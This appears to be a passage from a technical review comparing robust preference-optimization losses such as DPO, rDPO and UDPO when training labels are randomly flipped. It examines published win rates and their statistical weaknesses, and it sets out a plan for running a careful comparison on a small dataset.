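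The HH-RLHF experiments added no label flips. They measured each model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, reported as a percentage improvement over the starting model. With GPT-4 as judge, Llama-2-7B's win rate improved by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. With a Llama chat model as judge, GPT2-large's improved by 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, respectively.

These gains are weaker evidence than they look. The three Llama percentages all match whole-number counts out of 166 comparisons. If that was the sample size, the gap between rDPO and DPO is only nine comparisons. The tuning also favoured rDPO, because cDPO used the flip rate that worked best for rDPO.

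### Two studies of similar models

Nishimori et al. and Wang et al. both trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models on HH-RLHF with up to 40% of the labels flipped at random, so their results are easier to compare.

| | Nishimori and colleagues' run | Wang and colleagues' run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned |
| Training pairs | 20,000 | about 44,000 (helpfulness only) |
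| Passes | 1 | 3 |
| Batch size | 32 | 128 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Flip rate given to rDPO | the true added rate | best of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
| Opponent | a reference response | the starting model |
| Test prompts | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| DPO win rate, 40% flipped | 79.6% | 69.8% |
| rDPO win rate, 40% flipped | 79.7% | 84.4% |

Nishimori and colleagues also used 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. To compare losses alone, they left out ROPO's filtering and its newly generated responses. These are their win rates:

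| Loss | HH, none flipped | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, none flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO, but much of its lead is already present without added label flips. On UltraFeedback it leads by 3.0 points with the original labels and by 5.2 points with 40% of them reversed. On HH-RLHF the leads are 1.3 and 2.5 points. The original labels also contain errors, so some of the lead without added flips may come from handling those.

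With 1,024 prompts and a win rate near 80%, each win rate has a standard error of 1.25 points. If two models were judged on separate sets of prompts, a difference of less than about 3.5 points could plausibly be due to chance, and the sigmoid loss leads by only 2.5 points on HH-RLHF. Nishimori and colleagues report significance tests over ten random seeds, but they used those seeds to generate responses from finished models. The tests show that the same trained models would probably rank the same way on the same prompts, but not whether the ranking would hold if the models were trained again.

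Wang and colleagues report much larger differences. These are their results for the Llama model, including the summarization dataset TL;DR, for which they set β to 0.5:

| Loss | HH, none flipped | HH, 40% | TL;DR, none flipped | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
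| Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

UDPO comes first on HH-RLHF at 40% noise, but Dr.DPO beats it by almost six points on TL;DR. With a smaller model, Qwen-3-1.7B, the two are within a point of each other on TL;DR (71.3% for UDPO and 70.5% for Dr.DPO).

Three human annotators compared the Qwen model's answers to 100 HH-RLHF prompts before and after training with 40% of the labels flipped. They preferred the trained model's answer in 67.6% of cases with UDPO and 62.6% with DPO. With GPT-5 as the judge, the figures for the same prompts were 71.0% and 62.0%, so UDPO's lead was 5 percentage points with human judges and 9 with GPT-5.

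### Where the rankings change

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tested the losses in reward models, comparing the response each reward model selected from 20 with the starting model's default answer. Averaged over both datasets and three noise levels, the Llama results were 75.5% for the ordinary loss, 75.7% for both label smoothing and backward correction, and 79.4% for URM, the reward-model version of UDPO. In DPO training on the same data, backward correction raised the average from 71.4% to 84.7%.

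With 8-billion-parameter models trained on UltraFeedback, without added flips, backward correction gave the worst reward model in one case and nearly the best in the other:

| Loss | Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model, Qwen-3-8B | DPO-style training, Llama-3.1-8B | DPO-style training, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9% | 54.3% | 65.4% | 56.3% |
| Label smoothing | 66.5% | 52.9% | 63.1% | 55.1% |
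| Backward correction | 63.6% | 63.9% | 72.1% | 58.3% |
| Forward correction | 72.5% | 64.6% | 74.3% | 60.6% |

Forward correction performs best across these tests. It also helped when the researchers used the reward models for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen-3-1.7B with GRPO on HH-RLHF, sampling two responses per prompt. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate was 56.5% with URM and 48.5% with the ordinary reward model. When there are only two responses, GRPO's rescaling preserves only which one scored higher, so URM must have ranked them better.

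Cho and colleagues found that rankings also depend on the dataset. When they trained on UltraFeedback, ROPO won 59.6% of comparisons with DPO across 21 combinations of model and benchmark, second only to their own method, PLC-DPO. Across all 57 combinations, which include three other datasets, ROPO's average win rate was 46.7% and its lowest was 12.7%. It must therefore have averaged about 39% on the other 36.

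A baseline that Cho and colleagues call rDPO came second across the 57 combinations, with 55.5%. In a separate test with 30% of labels reversed, it won only 26.9% of comparisons on the Vicuna benchmark against DPO trained on unaltered labels, while ROPO won 56.9%. That benchmark has 80 questions, so each figure has a standard error of five or six percentage points. Cho and colleagues cite a different source for this baseline, so it may be another method with the same abbreviation.

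### Why the results for rDPO conflict

Reversing 40% of the HH-RLHF labels lowered DPO's score by only 4.9 points in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, compared with 15.6 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so a correction had little room to improve the former result. The most likely reason for the difference is the number of training passes. In one pass, the model trains on each wrong label only once, whereas three passes make memorization more likely. This is conjecture, because the studies also differ in their data, starting models and judges, and neither varied the number of passes.

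After three passes, rDPO lost only 3.6 points with 40% noise, although more passes should also have hurt it because its loss has no minimum on a memorized pair. Three passes over 44,000 pairs at a low learning rate may be too little training for its margins to grow very large, but neither paper reports the margins.

The sigmoid loss did improve on DPO in the one-pass study, so a lack of damage can't be the whole explanation. rDPO may have been implemented incorrectly. In the paper's appendix, the loss has a plus sign between its two terms, where backward correction has a minus. The printed formula is label smoothing divided by 1 − 2ε, so with an optimizer that cancels constant factors it would train almost exactly like cDPO. The results are consistent with this, as rDPO's win rates stay within 1.3 points of cDPO's at every noise level on both datasets.

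But the same appendix prints cDPO with its two weights swapped. At a flip rate of zero, that formula would train the model to prefer the worse response, but cDPO's actual results at zero match DPO's. The cDPO code must therefore differ from the printed formula, and the plus sign in rDPO may be a misprint too. The average training margin would show whether the rDPO runs used label smoothing or backward correction. At ε = 0.4, label smoothing would keep the margin below about 0.41, while backward correction would let it keep growing.

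Something besides correcting flips may also have inflated rDPO's gains in the three-pass study. On TL;DR with the original labels, rDPO already led DPO by 13.7 points, and IPO, which does not correct for flips, led DPO by 14.3. Backward correction also barely improved the Llama reward models on the best-of-20 test, which measures only ranking. If rDPO's large gains came from learning better rankings, those reward models should have improved too.

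rDPO's steadier push may have moved the policy further from the reference model, though this too is conjecture. With β = 0.5, DPO needs only a small change in the log-probabilities to reach a given margin, and a loss that pushes further may win more comparisons against the starting model. IPO's equal gain on TL;DR is evidence against this explanation, since IPO's fixed target should limit how far the policy moves. A DPO run on TL;DR with β = 0.1 would have helped test this, but Wang and colleagues fixed β for each dataset.

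A larger step size is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of UDPO multiplied by a constant that makes its steepest slope 1. The constant was between 4 and 18 for the settings they searched. They trained with AdamW, which should cancel the constant, and the two versions' average win rates differed by less than half a point for both models. The learning rate could matter more in the film review study, where it was 0.001, or 200 times the rate in the other two studies.

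Tuning probably accounts for only about one point of the corrected losses' win-rate advantage over DPO. Wang and colleagues tried three settings of each corrected loss at every noise level but only one setting of DPO, and they name no separate validation set. If the three settings are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1.3 points, the best of the three will look about one point better than it is. Wang and colleagues don't report which flip rate worked best for rDPO. If it was 0.1 or 0.2, their correction was much milder than the one Nishimori and colleagues applied at 40% noise.

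The two studies disagree mainly about rDPO. In both, under different training conditions, the losses that performed best give little weight to extreme margins. Wang and colleagues searched UDPO over a = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to flip rates of 0.29, 0.375 and 0.44. As the assumed flip rate approaches one half, the slope of the forward-corrected loss takes the same shape as the slope of the sigmoid loss. At a = 0.8, a pair with a margin of −5 gets 3.0% of the weight of a pair with a margin of zero, compared with 2.7% for the sigmoid loss and 199% for DPO. Dr.DPO, which also did well, is closely related to the sigmoid loss too.

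### How much this says about small datasets

All three studies used at least 10,000 pairs, and only the oldest used fewer than 20,000. But the noisiest of these datasets have small effective sizes. 20,000 pairs with 40% of their labels reversed are equivalent to about 800 clean pairs, as are about 2,200 pairs with 20% reversed.

The two datasets would still train differently. A model trained once on 20,000 different pairs has to learn what they have in common, and the effects of thousands of flipped labels largely cancel out. A model trained nine times on 2,200 pairs gets about the same number of updates but can memorize each label. The published comparisons therefore give some evidence of how well a loss extracts a weak signal, but very little of how it behaves once memorization begins, which is when rDPO's lack of a minimum should matter most.

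Most of the added errors were also independent of the pair, but in one test Wang and colleagues reversed labels more often when a reward model gave the two responses similar scores. With 40% of labels flipped in this way, Qwen-3-1.7B won 68.0% of comparisons after UDPO training, 63.7% after rDPO and 56.4% after DPO, compared with 73.0%, 68.1% and 58.2% with random flips. The order stayed the same, but the lead over DPO shrank by about three points for both corrected losses. None of these studies added errors that favour a particular kind of answer, such as the longer one, and such errors could change the order.

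Tests on a few thousand pairs are rare. In *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-6.9B on 6,400 prompts, each with one pair of responses. Their method divides every response into segments and weights each segment by a score from 0 to 4. The noise in their experiments lowers the preferred response's segment scores and raises the rejected response's by up to one point, which weakens the preference without reversing the label. They don't compare DPO, rDPO and the other losses when labels are flipped.

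They propose a backward-corrected loss for whole-label flips, but the formula contains an error. Both terms contain the loss for the same label, so they combine into the ordinary, uncorrected loss. The second term should use the loss with the two responses exchanged.

Zhou and colleagues tested SquareχPO using about 1,440 training pairs, and the differences they found were small enough to be due to chance. No published experiment seems to compare DPO, rDPO, forward correction and a symmetric loss when training for many passes over a few thousand pairs.

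### Running a comparison

A developer with a small dataset can do that experiment at low cost. Three passes over 4,000 pairs take about a tenth of the computation of one of Wang and colleagues' HH-RLHF runs with the same model. The following plan addresses the weaknesses of the published studies:

1. Before training, set aside two groups of randomly chosen pairs and have careful annotators relabel them. Use one group to choose settings and the other only for the final result. Keep pairs that share a prompt in the same group. With 400 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points.
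2. Collect about 1,000 further prompts for judging generated answers. These need no preference labels, so they are cheap even when labelled pairs are scarce.
3. Check each loss against the weights in the table at the start of this section. Calculating the gradient at margins of −5, 0 and 5 takes a minute and would expose a wrong sign or swapped weights.
4. Tune the learning rate separately for each loss, over the same range.
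5. For each loss that needs a flip rate, try several values of ε̂, including zero and values below the estimate. Give DPO a similar number of trials by varying β, so that the corrected losses don't win merely by having more chances.
6. Retrain the best version of each loss with at least five random seeds, changing the order of the data. If win rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of two points, that alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of 2.8 points. Five runs per loss reduce it to 1.3.
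7. Save checkpoints well past the point where validation accuracy peaks, to see how each loss behaves when it starts to memorize.
8. Judge all models on the same prompts, show each pair of answers to the judge in both orders, and record their lengths. The judge may favour longer answers, and rDPO produced longer ones than DPO in Afzali and colleagues' experiments.

Judging models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. If two models with win rates near 80% get different verdicts on 20% of 1,024 prompts, the smallest difference in win rate that is unlikely to be due to chance is about 2.7 points, compared with about 3.5 if each model were judged on separate prompts.

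The most informative result is a plot of answer quality against KL divergence from the reference model, estimated on responses sampled from each checkpoint. Human judges or a reward model not used in training should score answer quality.

Such a plot can help explain rDPO's gains. If rDPO's points lie further along the same curve as DPO's, rDPO has mostly moved the model further from the reference model, and DPO with a lower β or more steps should do as well. If rDPO gives better answers at the same divergence, the correction has improved what the model learned. A curve that rises and then falls shows overoptimization, and its peak shows how far that loss can move the model before its answers get worse.

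A developer can also test how the losses respond to noise by flipping an extra 10 or 20% of the training labels and repeating the runs. Random flips are the easiest to add, but if the relabelled pairs show that real errors cluster on certain kinds of response, adding errors in that pattern gives a more realistic test.
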